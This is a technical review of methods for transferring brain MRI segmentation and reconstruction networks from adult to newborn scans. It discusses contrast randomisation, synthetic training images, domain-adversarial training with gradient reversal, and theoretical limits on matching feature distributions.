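Narrow ranges for $\mu_L$ around values measured in newborns would produce images that resemble newborn scans, while wide ranges produce every kind of contrast. For example, *Comprehensive analysis of synthetic learning applied to neonatal brain MRI segmentation* (Valabregue, Girka and colleagues, 2023) uses the full range of 0 to 1 for every mean. If the means are independent, the six possible orders of brightness for white matter, grey matter and fluid are equally likely. About one synthetic image in six then has the order of a newborn T1-weighted scan (grey matter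 brightest, then white matter, then fluid), and another one in six has that of a newborn T2-weighted scan.

A second skull-stripping study, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Brain MRI Skull Stripping Trained on Adult Data* (Omidi, Shamaei and colleagues, 2024), combined the two approaches. It used a Gaussian mixture to make the adult training images more varied, and other edits to make them more like newborn scans.

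A simple mixture makes each tissue uniform apart from noise, but newborn white matter is patchy. One solution is to split a tissue into several subregions, each with its own random brightness. Zalevskyi, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Generalization in Fetal Brain MRI Segmentation*, did this for fetal scans. They merged the labels into four broad groups, such as all white-matter-like tissue, and split each group by brightness in the real scan. Accuracy rose with the number of subregions and levelled off at about six.

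### Randomising contrast beyond the newborn range

Domain randomisation varies the training images more widely than real images vary, so that real images from a new population fall within the training range. If a network has to outline the same structure at every possible brightness, it cannot rely on brightness to identify it, and a newborn scan is one more contrast. The developer does not need to know what newborn scans look like. SynthSeg (Billot and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach to brain segmentation with Gaussian mixtures, and SynthStrip applies it to skull-stripping. However, SynthStrip's training data included labelled scans of children aged 0 to 18 months, as Omidi and colleagues point out, so its good results on newborns do not show that randomised adult data are enough.

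Valabregue, Khemir and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *SIAM*. They trained a network on synthetic images made from the label maps of six heads, none of them an infant's. They randomised shape as well as contrast, making the cortex up to about 1 mm thicker or thinner. They compared their network with four other programs on scans of 20 babies from the Developing Human Connectome Project. The babies' postmenstrual age was about 45 weeks, so a baby born on its due date would have been about five weeks old, just past the neonatal period.

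| Program | Training images | Dice for grey matter |
|---|---|---|
| FastSurfer | Real T1-weighted scans of over 1,000 people | 0.263 |
| SynthSeg | Synthetic, from about 1,020 label maps | 0.824 |
| SuperSynth | Synthetic, details unpublished at the time | 0.864 |
| GOUHFI | Synthetic, from 206 label maps | 0.892 |
| SIAM | Synthetic, from 6 label maps | 0.912 |

FastSurfer scored 0.967 on one set of adult scans, so its failure on the newborn scans is a clear case of domain shift. The synthetic methods avoided most of that loss without imitating newborn images. The differences among them are harder to interpret, partly because SynthSeg and SuperSynth work with 1 mm voxels while the scans had 0.5 mm voxels. The test was also fairly easy for newborn data. The researchers chose the oldest healthy babies so that the cortex would be well folded, and the reference labels came from software rather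 than experts.

Valabregue and colleagues' 2023 study used label maps from 15 scanning sessions with newborns for training and tested the networks on 704 other sessions, at postmenstrual ages of 26 to 45 weeks. The anatomy was therefore familiar, and only the contrast was random. Plain randomisation reached a mean Dice of 0.87, while a network trained on real T2-weighted scans of the same 15 babies reached 0.96. Babies below 32 weeks were harder to segment. The plain version's score fell by a further 0.09, and the network placed large parts of the grey matter inside the white matter. When tested on T1-weighted scans of the same babies, the network trained on real T2-weighted scans scored below 0.10. The best synthetic version lost only about 0.04, mostly because the T1-weighted scans did not line up exactly with the reference labels.

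The most recent infant model, BabySeg, mixes real and synthetic images. Hoffmann, Zöllei and Dalca (2025), in *Deep infant brain segmentation from multi-contrast MRI*, wanted the robustness of random contrast together with details that are hard to synthesise. They changed the contrast of real scans with a random lookup table, which assigns a new brightness to each old one along a smooth random curve. Contrast inversion is a special case in which the curve is a falling straight line. For synthetic images, they drew separate values for the left and right sides of the brain, so one hippocampus could be bright and the other dark. Some of the other ranges were:

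| Change | Range |
|---|---|
| Shift of the head | up to 45 mm in either direction |
| Rotation | up to 30° in either direction |
| Local stretching | up to 18 mm |
| Drop in brightness across the image | 0–50% |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 0–10% |
| Loss of resolution along one axis | up to fourfold |

Wide variation is useful in infancy because a single scan can contain two kinds of contrast. Hoffmann and colleagues show a scan of a 4-month-old in which the cortex is bright at the front of the brain and dark at the back. Inverting the contrast between white and grey matter across the whole brain cannot produce such an image.

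BabySeg was tested on three groups: 20 newborns scanned at postmenstrual ages of 27 to 45 weeks, 10 newborns at 40 to 43 weeks, and 15 children aged 0 to 5 years. It was usually among the two most accurate methods. Its mean Dice score never fell far below 0.70, whereas the scores of two earlier infant models, Infant-SynthSeg and BIBSNet, did in several tests. Because all three models learned from infant data, the comparison shows how to use infant labels well, but not whether adult labels can replace them.

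### Head position, size and shape

Newborn heads also lie in the scanner at more varied angles than adult heads. Henschel, Kügler and colleagues (2023), in *VINNA for Neonates*, found a wider range of rotation in 90 newborns than in 90 adults, partly because newborns are small and scanned while asleep. The usual remedy is to rotate, shift and rescale the training images together with their label maps. After a rotation, the old voxels no longer line up with the new grid, so software fills in each new voxel's brightness by averaging its neighbours. It cannot average labels such as "hippocampus" and "white matter", so it copies the nearest one, and thin structures lose detail.

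VINNA avoids this by transforming its feature maps instead of the image. The first layers process the scan in its original position. The network then randomly rotates, shifts and rescales the feature maps, passes them through the inner layers and reverses the change before the final layers. The output therefore lines up with the original label map, which needs no resampling. In tests on newborns, adding ordinary image rotation and shifting to VINNA's training lowered the Dice score by 0.4% for the cortex, 0.28% for white matter and 1.15% for deeper structures. VINNA trained on 318 newborn scans, so these results compare ways to vary head position and do not measure transfer from adults.

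Training on adult anatomy also requires larger changes in size. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the brain doubles in volume in the first two years, so shrinking a two-year-old's brain to newborn size means scaling its length, width and height by about $1/\sqrt[3]{2}\approx0.79$. Both BabySeg and the 2023 study by Valabregue and colleagues scaled heads by 0.9 to 1.1, which may be enough for infant label maps. Adult label maps would need factors well below 0.79.

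Varying brain shape more widely in training can reduce accuracy on less abnormal brains. In *Towards contrast- and pathology-agnostic clinical fetal brain MRI segmentation using SynthSeg*, Shang, Kaandorp and colleagues trained a model on fetal label maps, oversampling brains with unusual shapes and deforming individual structures to imitate disease. They tested it mostly on fetal scans, but also on some from preterm newborns. Accuracy improved for brains with severe abnormalities and fell slightly for brains with milder abnormalities.

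### Does resemblance to newborns explain the benefit?

Moore and colleagues found that adding edited scans improved newborn reconstructions, but they did not compare their edit with a general one, such as random contrast changes. They acknowledge that the gain may not come from the edited scans' resemblance to newborn scans. Any second contrast might have made the network less dependent on adult brightness.

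Zalevskyi and colleagues made a similar comparison for segmentation. They used three sets of 40 fetal scans, taken between 20 and 35 weeks of pregnancy. The sets differed in hospital or in the software that assembled the images. They trained on one set and tested on the other two. The networks had the same design and differed only in the source of brightness in their training images.

| Source of brightness in the training images | Mean Dice |
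|---|---|
| Physical simulation with realistic T1 and T2 values | 0.633 |
| The same simulation with T1 and T2 drawn from wide ranges | 0.683 |
| Random brightness for each label (SynthSeg) | 0.722 |
| Random brightness for several subregions of each tissue | 0.749 |
| Real scans | 0.730 |

The realistic simulation did worst, and accuracy rose as brightness became more random. The simulator was slow and supplied only 6,000 images, which probably explains part of the difference. When the number of images was equal, the version with subregions still led by 0.039. Real scans did better than plain randomisation, so realism is not harmful in itself. An approximate simulation may have both too little variety and too little accuracy.

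Randomisation had a much larger advantage when the test contrast was very different. Zalevskyi and colleagues retrained their networks on 120 T2-weighted scans and tested them on T1-weighted scans of other fetuses. The network trained on real scans scored 0.437, and the one trained on random brightness with subregions scored 0.801. This change of contrast resembles the difference between adults and newborns more closely than a change of hospital does.

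The results of the 2023 newborn study by Valabregue and colleagues are more ambiguous. Adding simulated head motion to random contrast raised the mean Dice from 0.87 to 0.92. Splitting the white matter into subregions, which copies a known feature of newborn brains, helped less. The researchers suspect that the motion helped by accident, because it mixed neighbouring tissues and left bands that look like the layers in immature white matter. If so, the resemblance to newborn images did help.

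These findings may not apply to reconstruction. A segmentation network can ignore contrast because it outputs only labels, but a reconstruction network has to reproduce contrast correctly, and when k-space data are missing it relies on what it has learned about likely images. Very wide randomisation could make this learned information too imprecise to fill the gaps well. Imitating newborn images might therefore help more in reconstruction than in segmentation, but Moore and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether it does.

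A direct test would train the same network on the same 50 adult scans in five ways, with equal numbers of images and training steps:

| Training images | Question |
|---|---|
| Original scans, each used twice | Does extra training alone help? |
| Original scans plus the newborn-like edit | How large is the gain from the existing recipe? |
| Original scans plus smoothing and rescaling, without the swap | How much of the gain comes from the other steps? |
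| Original scans plus random brightness for each cluster | Does variety help as much as imitation? |
| The same, but leaving out every image in which white matter is brighter than grey matter | Does variety help without any newborn-like contrast? |

The last row is necessary because random brightness makes white matter the lighter tissue in about half of the images, so the fourth network would still train on many that resemble newborn scans. Every version except the unedited one should use the same smoothing, and none should include adversarial training, which would add a second possible cause of any difference in scores. Training each version several times would show how much the scores vary by chance.

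If the newborn-like edit scored clearly higher on newborns than both random versions, its resemblance to newborn images would be the likely reason. If the last version did equally well, variety alone would be enough. Testing the same networks on images of 18-month-olds, which already have close to adult contrast, would then show whether variety also helps at ages the newborn-like edit does not imitate.

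## Adversarial training for features that do not reveal the population

A network trained on original and edited adult scans can still treat them as two separate kinds of image. For example, it may tell them apart by their white matter and use different features for each. A newborn scan matches neither kind exactly, so both sets of features may fail on it. Domain-adversarial training discourages this separation by penalising latent features that reveal an image's domain. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*.

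### Three parts and one objective

The method divides a network into three parts. The feature extractor, with weights $\theta_f$, turns an image into latent features. The task head, with weights $\theta_y$, turns those features into an output, such as a brain outline. The discriminator, with weights $\theta_d$, is a small classifier that predicts from the same features whether the image came from the source or the target domain. In a U-Net, the encoder usually serves as the feature extractor and the decoder as the task head. Developers remove the discriminator after training because the finished model does not need it.

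Let $L_y$ be the task loss and $L_d$ the domain loss. If the discriminator gives the correct domain a probability *q*, then $L_d=-\ln q$. When the features reveal nothing and both domains are equally common, the best it can do is *q* = 0.5, which gives a loss of about 0.69. For *n* source images and *n′* target images, the objective is

$$E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\theta_d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{source}}L_y-\lambda\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{source}}L_d+\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{\text{target}}L_d\right)$$

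Training adjusts the feature extractor and the task head to minimize *E*, and the discriminator to maximize *E* by minimizing its own loss. The weight λ sets how much the domain loss counts. Target images appear only in the domain loss, so they need no task labels.

With a learning rate μ, each training step makes three updates:

$$\theta_y\leftarrow\theta_y-\mu\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_y}$$

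$$\theta_d\leftarrow\theta_d-\mu\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_d}$$

$$\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_f}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_f}\right)$$

The first two updates are ordinary gradient descent. In the third, the minus sign before λ moves the feature extractor towards features that make the discriminator less accurate. In experiments with deep networks, Ganin and colleagues replaced λ with 1 in the discriminator's update, so that it learned at full speed from the start.

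The simplest demonstration in "Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks" used points on a plane. The two classes formed interlocking crescents, and the target domain contained the same crescents, unlabeled and rotated by 35°. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while the adversarial network classified them all correctly. Many units in the ordinary network responded to the rotation, and adversarial training largely removed such units.

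### One step through the gradient reversal layer

Standard software minimises a single loss, so it cannot directly train one part of a network against another. Ganin and colleagues solved this by placing a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the discriminator. The layer passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation.

Suppose a single weight *w* in the feature extractor controls a feature *h*, and *h* rises by 2 when *w* rises by 1. Let μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.46. The other numbers are made up.

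1. In the forward pass, the image produces *h* = 1.5. The task head and the discriminator both receive 1.5.
2. In the backward pass, the task loss has a gradient of 0.3 with respect to *h*, and the domain loss has a gradient of 0.5. Lowering *h* would therefore reduce both losses.
3. The gradient reversal layer turns 0.5 into −0.46 × 0.5 = −0.23.
4. The two gradients add up to 0.3 − 0.23 = 0.07 at the feature, and so to 2 × 0.07 = 0.14 at the weight.
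5. The weight changes by −0.1 × 0.14 = −0.014. Without the discriminator it would have changed by −0.060.

The discriminator's weights come after the reversal layer, so their gradients keep their sign. A discriminator weight with a gradient of 0.4 changes by −0.04, which makes the discriminator more accurate.

### Why the pressure starts weak

Ganin and colleagues increased λ during training according to

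$$\lambda=\frac{2}{1+\exp(-10p)}-1$$

where *p* is the fraction of training completed. With the gradients from the example, the same weight would change as follows:

| *p* | λ | Reversed gradient | Sum at the feature | Change in *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.060 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | −0.23 | 0.07 | −0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | −0.38 | −0.08 | +0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | −0.50 | −0.20 | +0.039 |

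By *p* = 0.2, the domain loss outweighs the task loss for this weight and reverses its direction. This would be harmful at the start of training, when the feature extractor has not yet learned the task and the discriminator's answers are nearly random, so its gradients carry little information about how the domains differ. A network can also make its features uninformative about the domain by making them uninformative about everything, which is easier before it has learned anything useful. Omidi and colleagues chose the schedule so that their skull-stripping network would learn to find the brain before it adapted to newborns, and they expect any schedule with this property to work.

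The weak phase is short. If *p* rises evenly over the 450 epochs (passes through the training data) that Omidi and colleagues used, λ reaches 0.46 at epoch 45 and 0.76 at epoch 90. Moore and colleagues used the same formula for reconstruction. Ganin and colleagues had not tuned it, and other researchers have chosen formulas in which λ rises more slowly. *Transfer Learning from One Cancer to Another via Deep Learning Domain Adaptation* uses λ = *p*², which is 0.04 at *p* = 0.2 and 0.25 at *p* = 0.5. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Pediatric Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2024), which adapts a network from adults' tumours to children's, starts the reversal only once the discriminator has become very accurate. The discriminator's accuracy then falls slowly to chance.

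### Real newborn scans or edited adult scans

The skull-stripping and reconstruction networks use the same reversal layer, but their discriminators compare different images.

| | Skull-stripping (Omidi and colleagues) | Reconstruction (Moore and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Domains to tell apart | Adult and newborn scans | Original and edited adult scans |
| Newborn scans in training | 5, unlabelled | None |
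| Images that contribute to the task loss | Adult scans, original and inverted | All training images |
| Differences available to the discriminator | Any, including anatomy, motion and scanner | Only those that the edit creates |
| Type of method | Domain adaptation | Domain generalisation |

In the skull-stripping design, the discriminator can use differences that nobody thought to imitate in augmentation, and the encoder then learns to suppress them. Some of these differences have little to do with age, because the adult scans came from machines by three manufacturers and all the newborn scans came from one hospital's scanner. Suppressing scanner differences still helps if the model will run on that scanner. The small sample of five babies is a greater concern. Cutting the scans into small blocks supplies many training examples, but they all show the same five brains, so the discriminator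 may learn to recognise those brains instead of features common to newborns.

Contrast inversion makes adversarial training easier. If the source domain contained only original adult scans, knowing whether white or grey matter is brighter would be almost enough to identify a newborn. Adding inverted scans to the source domain makes this cue much less reliable and reduces the remaining difference between the domains. *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal* notes that adaptation is more likely to succeed when the domain shift is small. The second skull-stripping study by Omidi and colleagues also used adversarial training.

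Moore and colleagues' discriminator compared adult slices only with edited copies of those slices, so it could separate the two domains only by contrast, smoothing and errors in the edit. The method assumes that features unaffected by the edit will also be largely unaffected by the real differences between adults and newborns. This is plausible for contrast, which the edit imitates, but the training does not make the features less sensitive to newborn folding, head size or motion. If the edit leaves an artifact, such as thin bands around the ventricles, the network may partly learn to suppress an artifact that no newborn scan has.

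Because each edited slice is paired with a known original, a developer could also use a simpler method that directly penalises the difference between their features, without a discriminator. Adversarial training requires only that original and edited slices have similar features as groups, not that the features of each pair match. Moore and colleagues did not test the direct penalty, so it remains unclear whether their network needed a discriminator. The direct penalty cannot be used with real newborn scans, because they have no adult counterparts.

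### Where the discriminator attaches

A discriminator can only penalise information in the features it receives. In a U-Net, developers often attach it to the bottleneck, where the features are compact. But even if the bottleneck features contained no information about the population, the decoder could still receive that information through the skip connections.

*Rethinking U-net Skip Connections for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (Wilm, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024) changed the brightness of synthetic microscope images and measured how much the features changed at each layer of a U-Net. The change was largest at the first encoder level, shrank towards the bottleneck and rose slightly again in the decoder. Removing the uppermost skip connection improved accuracy on both familiar and shifted data, by up to 10% and 13% respectively on medical images, which included heart MRI from four scanner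 manufacturers. Removing all the skip connections made the network less accurate overall than the original U-Net. None of these networks used adversarial training, and the images did not include newborn brains.

Brain MRI shows a similar pattern. *First U-Net Layers Contain More Domain Specific Information Than The Last Ones* (2020) moved skull-stripping networks between six sets of scans. Retraining the first layers on labelled scans from the new set worked better than retraining the last layers in almost every test. The iSeg-2019 challenge tested segmentation of brain scans from infants about 6 months old across hospitals. One team attached its discriminator only to the bottleneck. According to *Multi-Site Infant Brain Segmentation Algorithms* (2020), this aligned only coarse features and may have neglected details needed for segmentation.

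Omidi and colleagues addressed the problem by giving the discriminator features from the final layer as well as the bottleneck. The final layer includes information from the skip connections, so the discriminator can detect it there. According to their update equations, the reversed gradient changes only the encoder, while the decoder learns from the segmentation loss alone. However, complete alignment at the final layer would favour wrong outlines, because its features are close to the finished brain outline and newborn brains are smaller than adult brains.

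The discriminator can also be connected to several layers. In *Unsupervised domain adaptation in brain lesion segmentation with adversarial networks*, Kamnitsas, Baumgartner and colleagues (2016) took a network that outlines brain injuries and adapted it to a database from a second scanner, in which one of the scan types was also different. Without adaptation, and using only the scan types that both databases shared, the network reached a mean Dice of 0.597. Attaching the discriminator to layer 2, 4, 8 or 10 alone gave 0.610 to 0.613, and attaching it to layers 4, 6, 8 and 10 together gave 0.627. The researchers argue that early connections remove domain information before it spreads, while later ones keep the network from recovering it. The gain from multiple connections was small compared with the standard deviation between patients, which was about 0.20.

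Placing the reversal layer early does not alone guarantee a good result. In the *CrossMoDA 2021 challenge*, where teams built networks that transfer between two types of MRI scan, one team attached the layer to early U-Net blocks because the domain shift was strongest there. The team finished 16th, although its other design choices may explain the ranking.

In Moore and colleagues' reconstruction network, information has more ways to bypass the discriminator. The network processes a scan in 12 rounds, each of which keeps the estimate consistent with the recorded k-space data and corrects it with a refinement module. The discriminator receives features only from the bottleneck of the last module. The reversed gradient changes all the layers before that point, including those in earlier rounds, but the discriminator does not check the earlier rounds' features directly. The current estimate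 of the scan also passes from round to round outside the modules.

Some of this leakage is necessary because a reconstruction network, unlike a skull-stripping one, has to reproduce the scan's contrast. If the output depended only on the last bottleneck, removing contrast information there would ruin the image. The bypasses let the network keep the contrast while the bottleneck features become more alike, but they also make it harder to know how much of the network the adversarial training has changed.

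### Aligning images instead of features

Adversarial training can also act on the images themselves. A generator network changes source images to look like target images, and the discriminator compares the results with real target images. The task network then trains on the changed images with the original labels. The generator learns its changes from target scans instead of applying hand-designed edits, so adapting a model to newborns this way requires newborn scans.

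In *Harmonized Segmentation of Neonatal Brain MRI*, Grigorescu, Vanes and colleagues (2021) compared feature alignment with image alignment on scans of babies at or near term-equivalent age. The source domain contained 403 scans, mostly of babies born at term, and the target domain 486 scans of babies born before about 33 weeks. For feature alignment, they gave the discriminator features from every level of the decoder. For image alignment, a 3D U-Net produced images in the style of the target scans.

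In earlier work by Grigorescu and colleagues, the generator enlarged the fluid around the brain. Babies born early tend to have more of this fluid, so the change made the generated images harder for the discriminator to distinguish from real ones. But the labels still marked the original boundary. To prevent this mismatch, the researchers added a loss that keeps each generated image similar to its original. The risk of a mismatch would be greater when adapting adult images to resemble newborn ones, because the generator could alter the size and folding of the brain. A strict similarity loss would keep the labels accurate, but it would also keep the anatomy adult.

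### How training can fail

If a discriminator performs no better than guessing, the features may contain no domain information, or the discriminator may be too weak to detect it. Moore and colleagues averaged each bottleneck channel over the whole image before passing it to a discriminator with one hidden layer. A channel with the values 4, 0, 0, 0 and one with the values 1, 1, 1, 1 both average to 1, so the discriminator cannot detect differences in where a feature occurs. The theoretical guarantee that Ganin and colleagues give for the method requires a discriminator that can represent at least every function that the task head can. A small classifier of averaged features does not meet this condition when the task head is a U-Net decoder.

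A discriminator can also be too confident. The gradient it sends back includes a factor of 1 − *q*, where *q* is again the probability it gives to the correct domain. This factor is 0.5 at *q* = 0.5 but only 0.01 at *q* = 0.99, so the feature extractor receives almost no signal when its features reveal the domain most clearly. One remedy is to train the feature extractor with swapped domain labels, which replaces the factor with *q*. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) combined this with alternating updates of the discriminator and feature extractor. This made training more stable in some early experiments, but the paper recommends trying both versions.

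**Training can also circle around a solution without reaching it.** *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training* (2023) analyses a model with one feature-extractor weight *a* and one discriminator weight *b*, whose solution is *a* = *b* = 0. Near that point, the discriminator's objective is roughly proportional to *ab*. Taking it as exactly *ab*, simultaneous updates are

$$a\leftarrow a-\mu b,\qquad b\leftarrow b+\mu a$$

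Each step multiplies $a^2+b^2$ by $1+\mu^2$, so with μ = 0.1 the weights are about 64% further from the solution after 100 steps. Smaller steps slow the drift but do not stop it in this model. In a full network, the task loss can stabilise training. However, Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) show in *Domain Adversarial Training* that gradient descent with a reversal layer can still lose its guarantee of convergence unless the learning rate stays below a limit. They replaced gradient descent with Runge–Kutta methods, which calculate gradients at several trial points before each step. In their experiments, this improved results by up to 3.5% with less than half the training iterations.

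If λ is too large, the network discards information it needs for the task. Kamnitsas and colleagues found similar accuracy for maximum weights between 0.05 and 1.0, but at 0.02 and 2.0 the Dice score was more than 0.01 below the best. Grigorescu and colleagues tried five values from 0.02 to 0.5 and chose 0.05. These values do not transfer directly to other tasks, because the balance also depends on the size of the task loss and its gradients. Moore and colleagues let λ rise to almost 1 and did not test other strengths because of the computation required. Adding the adversarial loss lowered their network's PSNR on adults by 3.1 dB at R = 4, which roughly doubles the squared error. They suggest that the network may have lost adult-specific information that helps reconstruction, but did not test this.

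The discriminator may also learn differences created by how the data were handled. Segmentation researchers often sample extra image blocks that contain an injury, which they can do only where labels exist. If they gave these blocks to the discriminator, it could associate injuries with the source domain. Kamnitsas and colleagues therefore drew separate, random blocks for the discriminator. *Domain-Adversarial Adaptation from MURA to In-House Radiographs* (2026), a study of elbow fractures in adults, processes source and target images together in one batch so that separate normalisation does not add another difference between them.

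Adversarial training can make a model worse on the target domain even when nothing has obviously gone wrong. Ganin and colleagues tested it on 12 transfers between types of product review. The adversarially trained network was more accurate than an ordinary network in nine, equally accurate in one and less accurate in two.

Choosing λ is difficult without labelled target data. In their smaller experiments, Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation. They trained a model on labelled source data and used it to label the target data, then trained a second model on those predicted labels and tested it on labelled source data. If the first model labels the target data badly, the second should also do badly, so they chose the settings that gave the second model the lowest error. A skull-stripping team could do this with unlabelled newborn scans, but it would double the training and could be unreliable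 with only a few babies. A team that keeps all newborn data out of training cannot use this method, but could compare values of λ on adult scans edited differently from those used in training. This would test robustness to new contrasts but not to newborn anatomy.

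## When matching feature distributions helps and when it cannot

A model may still fail on newborns even when adversarial training has made its adult and newborn features indistinguishable to any discriminator. Learning theory explains why, and shows which kinds of domain shift matching feature distributions can correct.

### Three terms that limit the error on newborns

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the target error for yes-or-no classification. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the shares of source and target images that a model *h* misclassifies. Then every model in a given class satisfies

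$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+J$$

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error on adults. Half the distance *d(S, T)* is the largest difference between the two domains in how often any two models in the class disagree. For example, if two models disagree on 2% of adult images and 40% of newborn images, half the distance is at least 0.38. Finding the exact value requires images but no labels. *J* is the lowest total error, adult plus newborn, that any single model in the class can reach. Ben-David and colleagues call this term λ, but here λ is already the weight of the adversarial loss.

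The proof compares *h* with the best joint model, *h\**. The newborn error of *h* is at most the newborn error of *h\** plus the share of newborn images on which the two models disagree. This share exceeds their disagreement on adults by at most half the distance, and their disagreement on adults is at most the sum of their adult errors. Adding these inequalities gives the bound. With an adult error of 5%, a half-distance of 10% and a *J* of 3%, the newborn error is at most 18%.

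The bound is too loose to guarantee a real network's error rate. Estimating the distance from a finite sample adds another term, which grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of images that the models can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of only 10, 1,000 images per domain and 95% confidence, this term alone is about 1.6, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is still useful because it identifies the quantities that affect the error.

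In adversarial training, the task loss lowers the source error and the reversed gradient lowers the distance between adult and newborn features. Neither lowers *J*, which depends on newborn labels unavailable during training. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) proved in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that replacing images with features can raise *J*, because the features may lack information that the best joint model needs, but can never lower it.

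### Perfectly matched features, wrong answers

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which matching feature distributions is harmful. Each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and belong to class 1 if they are above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and belong to class 1 if they are below 1½. The rule "class 1 between −½ and 1½" makes no mistakes in either domain, so *J* is 0.

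If the feature extractor adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no discriminator can separate them. But class 1 is then the upper half of that range in the source domain and the lower half in the target domain. Any classifier that labels a value correctly in one domain labels it incorrectly in the other, so its two error rates always sum to 100%, and a model with no source errors misclassifies every target input.

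A different extractor could have replaced each target input *x* with 2 − *x*. The features would match just as well, and both errors could be zero. The adversarial objective has the same value in both cases, so training does not favour the correct match.

An example by Johansson and colleagues has the same problem and is easy to adapt to T1-weighted brain scans. Suppose that white matter always lies deep and grey matter near the surface, that the two are equally common, and that a network may keep only one feature of each voxel.

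| Feature kept | Distribution in both groups | Adult error | Newborn error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Half deep, half near the surface | 0% | 0% |
| Brightness | Half light, half dark | 0% | 100% |

Both features have the same distribution in adults and newborns, and both work on adults, but brightness gives the wrong tissue for every newborn voxel. Adding contrast-inverted adult scans to the training data keeps the model from relying on brightness, so augmentation can supply information that matching distributions alone cannot.

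*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes adversarial training as appropriate when some representation keeps the information about the label and discards irrelevant information about the domain. This condition is necessary for matching to work, but not sufficient. Depth is such a representation here, yet the network could still learn to use brightness instead.

Results on real images vary as widely as these examples suggest. In *Transfer Learning from One Cancer to Another via Deep Learning Domain Adaptation* (2026), adversarially trained networks were 87% accurate on lung tissue and 75% on colon tissue, but only 41% on kidney tissue, where guessing would give about 50%. Matching some features to the wrong class could produce a score below guessing, but so could other faults.

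### When a disease is more common in newborns

Suppose a disease affects 10% of adults and 40% of newborns, and the features have the same distribution in both groups. The model uses only the features, so it flags the same share of each group. In any group, the error rate is at least the difference between the share flagged and the share with the disease.

| Share flagged in both groups | Lowest possible adult error | Lowest possible newborn error | Sum |
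|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 25% | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| 40% | 30% | 0% | 30% |

A perfect model would flag 10% of adults and 40% of newborns, and that difference alone would reveal something about the population. If a model instead flags the same share of both groups, its two error rates sum to at least 30%, whatever that share is, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. This holds even if the disease is obvious on every image. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, studied fairness between social groups and proved the general result that the sum is at least the difference between the groups in how common the outcome is.

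Incomplete matching lowers this minimum. If the model flags 20 percentage points more newborns than adults, the errors must sum to at least 10%. Zhao and colleagues had derived a similar limit specifically for domain adaptation, using the Jensen–Shannon distance between distributions. Their limit is also valid but weaker, with a minimum of only about 4.6% in this example.

Differences of this size occur in real datasets. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptation on two chest X-ray collections. Pneumonia appears in 23% of the images in the larger collection and 73% of those in the collection of children's X-rays. If the features matched perfectly, the error rates on the two collections would sum to at least 50%.

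Experiments with handwritten digits show the effect during training. Zhao and colleagues used datasets in which the digits occur with different frequencies. Accuracy on the target dataset rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source dataset kept improving. Johansson and colleagues removed all examples of one digit after another from the target data, and the adversarial network became steadily less accurate. They then trained a new classifier on the network's features with target labels, and it was almost as accurate as a network trained fully on the target. The features had therefore kept most of the information about the digits, and the accuracy had fallen because the two domains were matched incorrectly.

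### Anatomy that adult data do not contain

Adult and newborn data have overlapping support if every kind of newborn image also has a reasonable chance of occurring among adults. If they do, and the correct answer for a given image is the same in both groups, a developer can weight each adult image by how much more common its kind is in newborns. Weighting cannot make up for kinds of newborn images that never occur in adults.

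Matching feature distributions cannot ensure that a model detects bleeding in a newborn's germinal matrix, because adult brains lack this layer. Matching would move the features of an affected newborn's scan to a region that adult scans occupy, and the model would give the scan whatever label the adult scans there have. That label could be "bleeding" or "healthy", and neither the adult labels nor the unlabelled newborn scans determine which.

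Johansson and colleagues also show that a small distance between distributions can be misleading. They compare two sources, one that covers the whole target but has a different distribution, and one that covers only part of the target. A common distance measure is smaller for the second source, although only the first allows reliable learning. Coverage is enough, even when the distributions differ. This helps explain why networks trained on images with random contrasts can work on newborn scans, which have a very different distribution.

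Transfer is sometimes possible even when the raw images from the two domains do not overlap. In one standard test, networks learn from plain digits and are then tested on digits printed over colour photographs, which never occur in the source. According to Johansson and colleagues, earlier work reached more than 55% accuracy with source data alone, more than 80% after adaptation with unlabelled target images, and more than 95% with target labels. The digits kept their shapes against the new backgrounds. Reversed contrast in newborns resembles a new background, whereas the germinal matrix is more like a digit missing from the training set.

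### Matching by outcome and correcting for frequency

One way to address the prevalence problem is to match features separately for each outcome, so that diseased adults resemble diseased newborns and healthy adults resemble healthy newborns. The share of diseased patients can then differ between the groups. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) develops this approach, which assumes that some features have the same distribution in both domains for each outcome.

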